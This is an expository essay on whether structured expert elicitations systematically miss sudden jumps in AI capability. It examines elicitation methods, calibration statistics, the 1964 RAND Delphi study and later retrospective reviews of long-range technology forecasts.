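# Do structured expert elicitations systematically miss sudden jumps in AI capability?

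## What expert elicitation is, and what it means to miss a jump

Structured expert elicitation is a way to estimate things nobody can yet measure. Organisers follow a fixed procedure to ask a group of specialists the same questions and combine their answers, which are usually dates or probabilities. Engineers and public-health officials use it to judge the risks of volcanoes, nuclear plants and diseases. Researchers, companies and governments now use it to judge when artificial intelligence (AI) will gain particular capabilities. A common complaint is that these panels extend trends well enough but fail to predict sudden jumps. Whether the complaint is fair depends on what counts as a jump, what counts as missing one, and how many misses it takes to show a fault in the method rather than bad luck.

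Expert elicitation means seeking carefully reasoned judgements from experts about an uncertain quantity in their own field, often as probability distributions. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, gives this standard definition in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* and warns against treating elicitation as a cheap replacement for research.

### What goes in and what comes out

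In an expert elicitation, a panel of experts answers a list of questions. An answer may be a year, the probability of an event by a certain year, or a range. The better studies also include a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding what happened.

The Forecasting Research Institute often asks experts for a range in its monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median middle estimate was 18%. Experts also gave a low estimate, which they thought the actual share had a 75% chance of exceeding, and its median was 9%.

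Two kinds of spread lie behind any published number: each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts. Across the LEAP questions that allowed ranges, Murphy and colleagues found that the experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the total variation and disagreement between them for 51%. A forecast of a jump would usually appear in one of these two spreads, so anyone who reads only the median of the experts' middle estimates would usually miss it.

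### The main forms

In a one-off survey, each expert answers once, alone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US research organisation RAND, describes the largest AI example. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for a 50% chance of machines that outperform humans at every task. A survey a year earlier gave 2060. The 2023 survey also asked about full automation of labour, which requires businesses to adopt the machines as well, and the median date for that was 2116. Small differences in the target can move the answer by decades, and a one-off survey cannot show whether any individual has changed their mind.

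Delphi adds rounds. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, lists its three features: the experts' opinions stay anonymous, the organisers feed a summary of each round back to the group before the next, and a statistic expresses the group's view. In RAND's experiments the answers drew together as the rounds went on, mostly between the first and second, and accuracy rose where the experimenters could check it. (RAND's 1964 study had already turned the method on breakthroughs decades away.)

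*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a recent large Delphi study, surveyed 272 experts about 24 AI risks over three rounds. The experts gave ratings and reasons, saw their peers' responses and could revise their own. The published figures are panel averages, such as a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities within five years if no one adds new safeguards. Saeri and colleagues caution that these numbers "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

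In a repeated panel, organisers question the same people over months or years. LEAP began in June 2025 with 339 experts, as well as superforecasters (people selected for their record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-term political and economic questions) and members of the public. Its organisers tie part of the pay to accuracy. They can also repeat an old question to see whether the panel's forecasts have changed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a wave in which they did this.

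In a forecasting tournament, many people forecast the same questions, and the organisers rank them by accuracy once the outcomes are known. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had 169 participants and 172 questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of those questions now have answers.

The last form, Roger Cooke's "classical model", tests the experts before relying on their judgments. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for a set of quantities, often about ten, whose true values the analysts know or soon will. If an expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true values should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% in each of the two middle bands, and 5% above the 95th. The analyst compares these expected shares p with the observed shares s by computing 2N Σ s ln(s/p), where N is the number of test quantities.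 The analyst then converts the result into the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

If four of ten true values fall above an expert's ranges and the other six split evenly between the two middle bands, the statistic is about 11.8 and the accuracy score is about 0.008, which is poor. The analyst multiplies each expert's accuracy score by a measure of how narrow their ranges are, drops anyone below a cut-off, and uses the products as weights in an average of the experts' answers.

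Structured expert elicitation has a good record. In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that weighting experts by their performance on test quantities beat weighting them equally in 42 of 49 studies, as judged on test quantities held back from the weighting. Only 133 of the 516 experts passed a conventional 5% test of calibration. But the test quantities are things like air quality or gas-pipe failures, for which the true values can be found. Nobody has a set of past AI breakthroughs on which to grade AI researchers in the same way, and Sarma and colleagues point out that calibration on short-term, well-specified questions need not carry over to unprecedented events.

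Most other design choices have less evidence behind them. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, which combines a review of methods with controlled experiments, reports a lack of empirical evidence for almost all of them.

The results nonetheless reach decision-makers. Sarma and colleagues address US agencies, Congress and the national security community, and ask for monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extrapolate trends. Murphy and colleagues recruited the kind of experts policymakers would consult anyway. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites security studies in which experts estimate risk from AI systems' scores on hacking benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing systems).

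### Jumps, trend breaks and fast trends

People use "sudden progress" for at least three different patterns. Here is an invented series for each, with one reading a year on some measure of ability:

| Pattern | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 10 | 12 | 14 | 34 | 36 | 38 |
| Trend break | 10 | 12 | 14 | 18 | 22 | 26 |
| Fast steady trend | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |

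A jump is a single advance far ahead of the earlier trend, and it is naturally measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. In the top row, the trend is two points a year, which would put year 4 at 16. The actual value is 34, which is 18 points above the trend, or nine years of progress. Growth then returns to two points a year.

A trend break is a lasting change of pace with no single large step. In the middle row, the pace doubles after year 3. The next reading is only one year ahead of the old trend and easy to dismiss as noise, but by year 6 the gap is three years.

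In the bottom row, the score doubles every year from start to finish. A forecaster who knew only the first three readings and drew a straight line through the last two of them would predict 10 for year 6, which is 22 points too low. The error is large and may well feel like a shock to the forecaster, but it comes from underestimating a steady trend, not from missing a jump. It also has a different remedy, which is to plot the logarithm of the score. Sarma and colleagues cite real AI measurements of this kind, in which the length of research-like task that a system can complete doubled roughly every seven months from 2019.

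Whether a series jumps can also depend on the scoring. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and in five successive years a model gets each step right 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. The share of whole problems it solves is then 0.1%, 0.6%, 3%, 11% and 35%. Accuracy on each step rises evenly, while the test score seems to jump. Sarma and colleagues describe research that found this effect in language models, where sharp transitions turned into smooth improvement once the researchers replaced all-or-nothing marking with a finer measure. Anyone who claims that experts missed a jump therefore has to name the measure, which should be the one the experts were given.

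### Four ways to miss

Sometimes an elicitation misses a jump because the organisers didn't ask about it. A panel that forecasts only test scores, for instance, makes no forecast about AI systems that speed up AI research. The risk is probably greatest for unprecedented events, because organisers need outcomes they can verify and such events are hard to specify. Organisers can reduce the risk by letting experts help choose the questions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes a Delphi whose first round consisted of four open questions, including one about which topics researchers neglected. Organisers can also ask about the jump directly. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, introduces a LEAP wave with questions about the idea that AI-driven research will set off an explosion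 of capabilities.

An elicitation can also miss a jump that the organisers did ask about, because every expert thought it unlikely. No method of averaging can fix this, since an average is never higher than the highest individual answer. If the elicitation is at fault, it is because of whom the organisers invited or how they asked the question.

A third possibility is that some experts saw the jump coming, but the published figure didn't show it. If three experts out of ten say 60% and the other seven say 5%, the median is 5% and the mean is 21.5%. Neither number shows that three experts thought the event more likely than not. Experts were less sharply divided when LEAP asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Murphy and colleagues report a median of 60%, with a quarter of the experts above 81% and another quarter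 below 30%. Their paper includes these quartiles, but headlines usually leave them out.

Finally, the experts may expect the event but put it at the wrong date. The 2022 tournament asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached gold-level performance in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Such low probabilities could mean that the forecasters had nearly ruled out the event, or only that they expected it later, and one needs the whole distribution of dates to tell which. The difference matters to a government because it can prepare for an event it expects late, but not for one it has ruled out.

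### When misses count as systematic

A forecaster who gives events a 10% chance expects them to happen one time in ten, so a single occurrence does not show that the forecast was wrong. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Misses are systematic only if advances that seemed unlikely happen more often than the stated probabilities imply, and if this recurs across panels and subjects. The procedure is then a more plausible cause than one unlucky group.

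The test is simple when events are independent. If a panel gives a 10% probability to each of 20 independent advances, it should expect two of them to happen. If those probabilities are right, the chance of seeing none is 12%, and the chance of seeing five or more is about 4%. The chance of eight or more is the sum, for k from 8 to 20, of C(20, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(20−k), where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k events out of 20. That is about 0.0004, or once in 2,400 trials, so eight such advances would be strong evidence that the panel's probabilities were too low.

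Cooke and colleagues used this kind of argument to show that some experts are better than others. If the differences between experts were only noise, the panels' average accuracy should have passed a certain high threshold in about 2.45 of 49 studies, but it did so in 20.

The answers to AI questions are not independent, because many of them depend on the general pace of progress. Three of the tournament's other AI questions concerned language models' scores on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, and the superforecasters gave the actual results probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. If these questions and the Olympiad question, at 2.3%, were independent, the chance of all four results would be about one in 32,000. That figure makes the combined result look far less likely than it was, because all four results had the same cause, which was that language models improved faster than most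 participants expected.

The forecasters' beliefs are correlated in the same way. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to give higher benchmark forecasts.

A simple model shows how much this weakens the test. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI progress is fast and an 80% chance that it is slow. Each of the 20 advances has a 40% chance of happening if progress is fast and a 2.5% chance if it is slow. Each advance still has a 10% chance overall, so a panel that gives each one 10% is perfectly calibrated. But the chance of eight or more surprises is about 12%, compared with one in 2,400 if the advances were independent. The correlation between any two questions is 0.25, so the 20 questions provide about as much information about the total as three and a half independent ones.

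Adding more panels has limited value. Sarma and colleagues observe that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, so they can make the same errors. Forecasts from different decades and about different technologies are better evidence than forecasts of another twenty AI benchmarks from the same two years.

A fair test must also count the jumps that experts forecast but that never came. In the 2022 tournament, the median domain expert expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups, which had underestimated AI, also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be far cheaper than it turned out to be. Epoch AI also found that forecasts were too high on one of its 2025 benchmarks.

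False alarms matter because a panel could avoid missing any jump by predicting one every year. Never predicting a jump avoids false alarms and scores surprisingly well. Individual participants in the tournament failed to beat a rule that assumed no change, which the Forecasting Research Institute attributes partly to the many questions about improbable events that did not happen. Misses also have to be judged against all the questions as they stood before anyone knew the answers. If a panel gives 10% to each of 100 possible jumps and ten happen, its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but a critic who starts from those ten will count ten failures.

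## The 1964 RAND Delphi study and its forecasts of breakthroughs

In September 1964 RAND published *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964). Theodore Gordon, a RAND consultant, and Olaf Helmer, who helped develop the Delphi method, had spent a year asking experts what the next half century would bring. The report's forecasts are complete enough to count hits and misses fairly. They give dates for more than a hundred developments, and most of those dates have passed.

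### The panels and the rounds

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 of them answered at least one questionnaire. RAND employed 35 of the 82 and used another seven as consultants, so just over half had ties to the organisation behind the study. The largest groups were engineers (20) and physical scientists (17). The science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke took part.

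The study had six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and future weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and an average of 14.5 people per panel answered each one. Membership was unstable, and on the science panel 47% of the participants answered only one questionnaire.

One of the science panel's items, the popular use of drugs to control personality, shows how a forecast could change between rounds. The item came from answers to the first questionnaire. In the second, each expert divided 100% probability among periods running from the next few years to after 2013. The organisers then calculated the year by which each expert's cumulative probability reached 50%. The median of those years was 2050, and the quartile range (the span of the middle half of the answers) ran from 1984 to 2050.

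The organisers suspected that panel members had read the item in different ways, so in the third questionnaire they asked about widespread and socially accepted use of non-narcotic drugs that produce specific psychological reactions. The median fell to 2000. In the fourth questionnaire they passed on a minority's argument that this would take 50 years or more, because research had barely begun and the public would object. The panel's final median nevertheless moved earlier, to 1983, with a quartile range of 1980 to 2000.

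Nothing in pharmacology seems likely to justify a 67-year shift in about four months. Gordon and Helmer supposed that the sharper wording had helped to narrow the range, but they could not tell whether it had also moved the median. Some of the panel had also changed in the meantime. The final date looks fairly precise, but slightly different wording might have put it decades later.

### The search for discontinuous advances

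The organisers opened their first question to the science panel with a warning that a study built on extrapolating current technology almost unavoidably leaves out "discontinuous state-of-the-art advances". To address this, they started from needs, on the principle that necessity is the mother of invention. They asked for inventions and breakthroughs that the experts thought "both urgently needed and feasible within the next 50 years".

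After sorting, the panel's answers came to 49 items. These included reliable weather forecasts, but also telepathy, the breeding of apes for low-grade labour, and long comas as a form of time travel. Fear of looking foolish therefore does not explain anything the panel may have missed.

One of the question's two conditions, that a breakthrough be "urgently needed", brings in things people already want, such as cheap energy and cures for disease, but tends to leave out inventions whose uses become clear only after somebody has built one. For example, the laser first worked in 1960, and by 1963 the panels had found many uses for it. At least five items in their final lists involve lasers, from space communications to weapons. Experts asked the same question in 1955 would probably not have listed the laser, because hardly anyone saw a need for one.

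The word "feasible" excludes advances that no expert can yet see how to achieve, so the list contains only things that people both want and can imagine. The list may well be too optimistic, because people who have just called an invention urgently needed may not judge impartially when it will arrive.

The organisers then narrowed the list. After the second questionnaire, they judged that the science panel roughly agreed on 10 of its 49 items. They chose 17 of the other 39 for further questions, at their own discretion, and dropped the remaining 22. On the weapons panel, 26 of 58 suggestions were dropped because a majority thought them infeasible, ineffective or both. This filtering saves time, but it can exclude sudden jumps, because an advance that most of a panel thinks infeasible would count as a jump if it happened.

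Gordon and Helmer acknowledged a shortcoming of studies like theirs, which "cannot hope to uncover the unexpected, spectacular, unanticipated breakthroughs" and have to concentrate on dating developments that one can extrapolate from the present. One respondent expected a single overwhelming breakthrough, the realisation in behavioural science that nobody can predict the future because it depends on discoveries not yet made.

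The historian Jenny Andersson writes in *The Great Future Debate and the Struggle for the World* (2012) that Gordon and Helmer presented what they argued was a general theory of prediction. In the 1964 paper itself, however, they hoped only that the experts' reasons might, with luck, supply the nucleus of such a theory.

### Forecasts and outcomes

The dates in the table below are median estimates of the year by which an event was as likely as not to have happened. Gordon and Helmer listed the items in order of date, so where the table gives a range, its limits are the dates of the neighbouring items. "By 1984" and "by 2000" come from their sketches of the world in those years.

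| Development | Even-chance date | What had happened by 2020 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed Moon landing | 1968–1970 | Landing in July 1969 | Right |
| Oral contraceptives, or another cheap and simple method | 1970 | On sale in the US from 1960 | Right, but already under way |
| Automatic translation | 1971–1975 | Crude systems in the 1970s, fluent ones in the 2010s | Right event, decades too early |
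| Central data store with wide access | 1975–1983 | Searchable commercial databases in the 1970s | Right |
| Robots for housework, refuse collection and sewer inspection | 1979–1990 | Robot vacuum cleaners from the early 2000s, but no general household robot | Mostly wrong |
| Permanent Moon base | By 1984 | None | False alarm |
| Crewed fly-bys of Mars and Venus | By 1984 | None | False alarm |
| Fusion power | 1986 | No power station | False alarm |
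| Regional weather control at acceptable cost | 1990 | None | False alarm |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | None; vaccines still target particular diseases | False alarm |
| Correction of some hereditary defects by changing genes | 2000 | First approved trial in 1990, treatments on sale in the 2010s | Right |
| Crewed Mars landing | By 2000 | None | False alarm |
| Control of gravity | 2063 | None | Not yet due |

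Some of the successes deserve little credit as forecasts of breakthroughs. American doctors could already prescribe the contraceptive pill when the panel predicted when it would arrive, and the US government had committed in 1961 to landing on the Moon. Gordon and Helmer noticed that the space panel agreed closely about the next 15 years, and attributed this to the "rather firm timetable" that the specialists expected to keep.

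The forecast about genes is more impressive. In 1963 nobody could deliberately change a gene in a patient. A minority of the panel thought this would come after 2000 or never, because doctors would have to intervene in the embryo, which they could not reach. In the first approved trial, doctors avoided that problem by altering blood cells taken from a four-year-old girl. The panel foresaw a real discontinuity and dated it about right, which is the best evidence in the study that a panel can do so.

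The false alarms matter more because the experts were confident in them. The science, automation and space panels also gave the year by which they were 90% confident each event would happen. For events with even-chance dates up to 2000, the 90% date was typically 1.8 times as far away as the even-chance date. Fusion power had an even-chance date 22 years ahead, so at the typical ratio its 90% date would be 40 years ahead, in 2004. The same calculation gives 2000 at the latest for the Moon base, 2011 for weather control and 2018 for general immunisation.

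Three years later, Helmer expressed similar confidence in *Prospects of Technological Progress* (1967). He called it "virtually certain" that there would be a permanent colony on the Moon by 2000, and said people would almost certainly have landed on Mars by then. He considered economically competitive fusion power very probable.

The table shows only a selection, and the science panel's full list allows a fairer count. Of its 31 final items, 19 had even-chance dates no later than 2000. Gordon himself later assessed many of these in a handbook chapter, *The Delphi Method* (Gordon, 2016). He lists 13 forecasts from the 1964 study as on target, all of them among the 19. Three of his "big misses" are also among the 19: fusion, weather control and general immunisation. He leaves the other three unmarked, including a reform of physical theory to end the confusion between quantum mechanics and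 relativity, which has not happened.

The science panel scored 13 out of 19. The chapter covers Delphi studies published up to September 2008, by which time most of the 19 items had reached their typical 90% dates, so a well-calibrated panel should have had roughly 16 or 17 right. The true score is probably lower than 13, because Gordon marks generously. He counts automatic translation as on target although it came decades late, and he shortens the commercial production of synthetic protein for food to "synthetic proteins". The panel was too optimistic, but its score is not bad for forecasts reaching 36 years ahead.

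RAND's own retrospective is more favorable and less complete. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020) reports that many predictions came true, including artificial organs, oral contraception and automatic translation, but it does not score fusion power or the Moon base. Among the misses, it lists one panelist's prediction that armies would control gravity and lift enemy troops off the ground. The gravity control forecast actually came from the science panel, whose median date was 2063, with a quartile range from 2030 to "never". Gordon and Helmer added the idea of lifting enemy troops when they suggested military uses for other panels' forecasts. They were still surprised that the panel had not rejected gravity control outright.

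The population panel made a different kind of mistake. It forecast a break in the trend, expecting growth to slow within a generation, and put the world's population in 2000 at about 5.1 billion. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Extending the early 1960s growth rate of about 2% a year would have given about 6.4 billion, which is much closer. Growth did slow, but later than the panel expected.

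### Why the panels expected too much

Gordon and Helmer asked only the science panel about urgent needs, so that question cannot be the whole explanation. They asked the weapons panel for developments with a reasonable chance of occurring, and its final list still included mind reading and the mass hypnosis of enemy populations. One respondent noticed a general mood among the scientists, "a feeling that hardly anything is beyond us".

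In space, the problem was mostly a lack of money and political will. Astronauts last walked on the Moon in 1972, and no government has since paid for a base there or a voyage to Mars. Gordon later used a crewed landing on Mars as a made-up example to explain Delphi. His imagined reason for a late date was that robots can do everything people can do there, so there is little reason to pay for the trip, and this is a fair account of what happened.

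In the 1964 study, only the weapons panel gave separate dates for ordinary levels of effort and for a crash programme. Its members thought a crash programme would at least halve the wait for more than half of the weapon systems. If the space panel had also given two dates, readers could now tell whether its members had misjudged the engineering or only the budget.

Fusion power is a clearer example of a failed forecast, because governments kept funding the research and the physics and engineering turned out to be harder than the panel expected.

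Some items also combined several forecasts. The automation panel gave one date for robots that would collect refuse, do housework and inspect sewers, though those jobs differ greatly in difficulty. Gordon later warned that putting two events into one question was a common mistake.

### What the panels left out

The personal computer and the public computer network are obvious omissions from the final lists for science, automation and space. But the panels had come closer to them than those lists suggest. The automation panel's second questionnaire included an item that appears to read "Personal 'pocket size' high-speed computers", a few lines below one about a permanent telephone number for each individual. The science panel's 49 items included shrinking electronics to the molecular level, which is roughly the direction that led to personal computers.

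None of the three ideas reached the final lists. A panelist had suggested a small personal computer, but later questionnaires left it out. Gordon and Helmer partly acknowledged the general problem, writing that they should have pressed harder for the reasons behind minority opinions and might then have kept "items that were rejected early".

The forecasts closest to a public network were the central data store, automatic libraries, and newspapers printed in the home by remote facsimile. In each, a central institution supplies information to users. None of the final lists includes a network on which ordinary people write to one another or publish for themselves. Helmer came closer in 1967, when he imagined improving Delphi studies by having specialists around the world interact through consoles connected to one central computer.

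The personal computer was probably not a jump at all. By Helmer's figures, the cost of computer components had fallen by a factor of 100,000 between the mid-1940s and the mid-1960s, and their speed had risen by the same factor. Costs had halved about every 14 months for 20 years, and he expected the trend to continue for some time. Another ten years at that pace would cut costs by a further factor of about 300. Manufacturers began selling personal computers in the mid-1970s. To forecast them, the panels would only have needed to extrapolate a fast, well-known trend and work out its consequences.

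The public network is a better example of a real discontinuity that the panels missed, since no measured trend led to it. Its absence from the forecasts is even more striking because RAND itself had published the engineer Paul Baran's design for a communications network in August 1964, a month before the forecasts came out. Baran's network broke messages into small blocks and sent them by many routes, as the internet does now.

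The panels therefore erred in both directions. They predicted many jumps that never came, but it is harder to find jumps that did come and that they had not thought of. The experts in the 1964 study were more inclined to expect revolutions, though the wrong ones, so the study does not fit the complaint that expert panels merely extend trends.

### How the forecasters later judged the method

Gordon came to think Delphi was, as he wrote, "no more accurate, probably, than any expert, single or composite". He valued the ideas it produces and the reasons people give for extreme positions. But he never gave the method up. According to Glenn (2024), in *A great gentle Giant has left us*, he was still analysing a Delphi study of artificial general intelligence at the end of his life.

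*The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a 1977 paper, notes a slight disenchantment with the early studies. In their defence, it argues that forecasts are often bound to be inaccurate and should therefore be judged by how well they separate genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty.

That is a reasonable standard, and the 1964 study meets it in some places. The range for gravity control ran from 2030 to "never", so readers could see that the experts had very little idea. But the range for fusion power was 1980 to 2000. A planner would have concluded that only the decade was in doubt, when it was far from certain that any fusion power station would start up in the twentieth century.

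## Later reviews of long-range technology forecasts

The RAND panels of 1964 expected too many breakthroughs, but one study cannot show whether that was typical. Reviewers have since checked other sets of old forecasts and found that the share that came true ranged from 14% to 89% across reviews. Much of that spread comes from differences in how they counted, and almost none of the reviewers could have detected a development that the forecasters never thought of.

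The best-known list dates from 1967, when Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by 2000. They drew on five years of work at Kahn's think-tank, the Hudson Institute, and did not poll a panel by a fixed procedure. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight technologists rate each item on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" for a remarkable prediction to "What?" for a baffling one. An item counted as correct if its average rating fell in the top two grades, and about 45 did. The judges gave high ratings to predictions of cheap worldwide communication and the business use of computers, and some of their lowest to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

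In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) accepts these scores and asks how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, at odds of up to five to one in favour, or 83%. Each of the 100 items on the main list should therefore have been likelier than 83%, so they should have expected at least 83 successes. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident, but grants that many items are vague and that Kahn and Wiener said in the book that they weren't trying to predict. Nobody in 1967 asked other experts about the same items, so it is hard to say how difficult the list was.

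### What a list of forecasts cannot show

Here are Albright's results in a table that also has room for what Kahn and Wiener left out:

| | Happened by 2000 | Did not happen by 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | About 45 | About 55 |
| Not forecast | Unknown | Unknown |

Albright's score of 45% is the share of Kahn and Wiener's listed innovations that arrived, so it measures false alarms and badly misdated items. The complaint that experts miss jumps is about how many of the major innovations that arrived were on the list. If Kahn and Wiener overlooked 10, they caught 45 out of 55, or 82%. If they overlooked 100, they caught only 31%, but Albright's score would still be 45%.

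To fill the bottom-left cell, a reviewer would have to list the period's major innovations without looking at the forecasts, then check how many the forecasts contained. None of these reviews did so. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, acknowledge this gap in their own study and call it perhaps a far more profound limitation than the difficulty of judging individual items. The results would still need sorting, because they would include both sudden jumps and slow developments that nobody happened to mention.

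### What became of Delphi forecasts

Ono and Wedemeyer (1994), in *Assessing the Validity of the Delphi Technique*, come closest to testing whether panels forecast trends better than sudden events, because they scored the two separately. They asked 25 communications experts to judge how 24 trends and 17 events had turned out in Hawaii by 1991, then compared the answers with forecasts from a Delphi study 16 years earlier. The trend forecasts correlated significantly with the outcomes. About half of the event forecasts that the experts could judge were right.

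This only loosely supports the complaint that expert panels miss sudden jumps. A correlation shows that the panel put the trends in roughly the right order, but a panel that forecast half the true growth rate for every trend would still get a perfect correlation. The wrong event forecasts may also be events the panel expected that never happened, which is the opposite of missing a jump.

A study by Parenté and Anderson-Parenté was better designed to catch surprises. According to Kott and Perconti's summary, forecasters in 1981 considered 18 scenarios for mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. By 2011, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) had proved right. Any rejected scenario that happened would count as a surprise, but the total of five errors doesn't show how many were of that kind. The sample is also tiny, and coin tosses would get 13 or more right about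 5% of the time.

Japan has by far the largest record. Its government has run a national Delphi survey about every five years since 1971, usually with two rounds, a horizon of 30 years and between 1,300 and 2,500 respondents. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that expert panels later judged about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys to be fully or partly realised.

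That figure includes many topics that were only partly realised. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) compares the surveys about 20 years after each. Between the first survey and the fifth, the share of topics fully realised fell from 28% to 10%, while the share partly realised rose from 36% to 58%. The combined rate therefore barely changed, from 64% to 68%. The later surveys included more basic science, so their topics may have been harder.

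The choice of topics may have raised the first survey's score too. Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) scored 530 of its 644 topics, those due before 1991 and, apparently, later-dated ones that had already come true. The institute's more recent review, *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), covered 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys and again arrived at about 70%. Its "partly realised" class includes topics with unclear definitions that had come true to some extent.

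The Japanese record contains some surprises that are not labeled as surprises. The sixth survey asked when researchers would be able to clone livestock from an ordinary body cell, and the experts' median answer was 2015. In February 1997, just after they had answered, scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep. She had been born the previous July, so the experts had predicted an 18-year wait for something that had already happened. The assessors of the first five surveys did not compare forecast years with actual years, so their rule would count the Dolly forecast as a success. Yokoo uses the case to show how a median can hide a prescient minority, but the median would have been just as late without such a minority.

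The false alarms include another surprise. Experts in the fifth survey forecast that by 2004 an international network of ISDN, a standard for digital telephone lines, would cover almost every country. The assessors marked this as unrealised because an alternative technology had arrived. Japanese panels foresaw many uses of the internet but were less good at predicting which network would become dominant. As early as 1971, they forecast that a worldwide network for booking travel and hotels would arrive in 1980.

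Realisation rates also don't measure how widely a technology spreads. *Predictive value of horizon scanning for future scenarios* (Washida and Yahata, 2020) cites a separate Japanese government forecast from 1991. Even assuming a breakthrough, that forecast put the domestic market for personal communications at about $2 billion in 2000 and $5 billion in 2010. The market for personal mobile phones was already about $10 billion in 1999 and had passed $20 billion by 2005. A score based only on whether mobile phones exist would count this forecast as correct.

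### Early, late or never

In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Mullins (2018) scored forecasts on their dates. He took forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents and could check whether 435 of them came true. A forecast succeeded if the event came within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. For example, an event forecast in 1964 for 1984 had to happen between 1978 and 1990. About 35% of the forecasts succeeded.

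Forecasts based on measured trends passed 48% of the time, and those based on expert opinion passed 16%. Nearly all of the 61 expert forecasts came from the 1964 RAND study, while the trend forecasts came from three documents, on space technology, urban population and agriculture. The gap therefore partly reflects how hard the subjects were to forecast, as well as the methods used.

Mullins's results also do not show that the experts beat an uninformed guess, although Mullins reports that every method did. The guess had a 21% chance of success. The experts scored 17% after outliers were removed, and the statistical test showed only that they were not significantly worse than the guess. However, the 21% figure is too high because it assumes that every event happens within 59 years, and many of the RAND panels' events have never happened.

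Scoring forecasts by date reveals events that happened earlier than expected, which are the closest a list of expected events can come to showing a missed jump. Of the 61 expert forecasts, 10 came true inside the forecast window and 12 outside it, and Mullins has no arrival date for the other 39. Excluding three extreme cases, the events that did occur were 6.3 years early on average. That would suggest the RAND panels were too cautious, although they also wrongly expected a permanent Moon base by 1984.

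The average error leaves out events that never happen, because they have no arrival date. Suppose a panel dates three inventions to 1990, and they arrive in 1980, in 1990 and never. The two that arrived came five years earlier than forecast on average, although the panel's worst mistake was the third. Some inventions may also seem early because the forecast was misread. The RAND panels expected a light rocket weapon for individual soldiers by 1984. Mullins's researchers matched this to the bazooka of 1942 but suspected that they had misunderstood the forecast.

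*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study by some of the same analysts, separates the two kinds of error more usefully. Expert methods produced the most forecasts that eventually came true, while quantitative methods predicted timing best. Under the same 30% rule, 14% of the study's forecasts beyond ten years succeeded, compared with 35% in Mullins's. The success rate appears to depend heavily on which documents the reviewers choose.

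### Computing against energy, space and materials

The reviews agree more on which fields are easier to forecast. Albright judged about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication to be right, but no more than 50% in any of the other eight fields, which included aerospace and materials. In Japan, a high proportion of information technology forecasts were fully realised, while energy and transport forecasts did poorly. Cost was a major obstacle in energy and space, where a technology can work but be too expensive for anyone to be willing to pay for it.

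Kott and Perconti found the same split in military technology. They had ten US Army scientists judge 81 forecasts about 2020, taken from five 1990s sources that included a novel and a magazine article. A technology counted as real if anyone in the world had tested a complete system, put one on sale or used one, even experimentally. The forecasts scored an average of 0.76 out of 1. Those about sensing, command systems and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

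Albright attributes the high scores for computing and communications to trends of rising capability and falling cost that were already long established by 1967. If so, the scores show that forecasters can extend a fast, steady trend, but are weak evidence about whether they can predict jumps. Mullins's review supports this explanation with the result for NASA's *Outlook for Space*, which extended measured trends and got 19 of its 28 verified forecasts (68%) right within the 30% window. Some developments in space can therefore be predicted, despite the false alarms of 1964.

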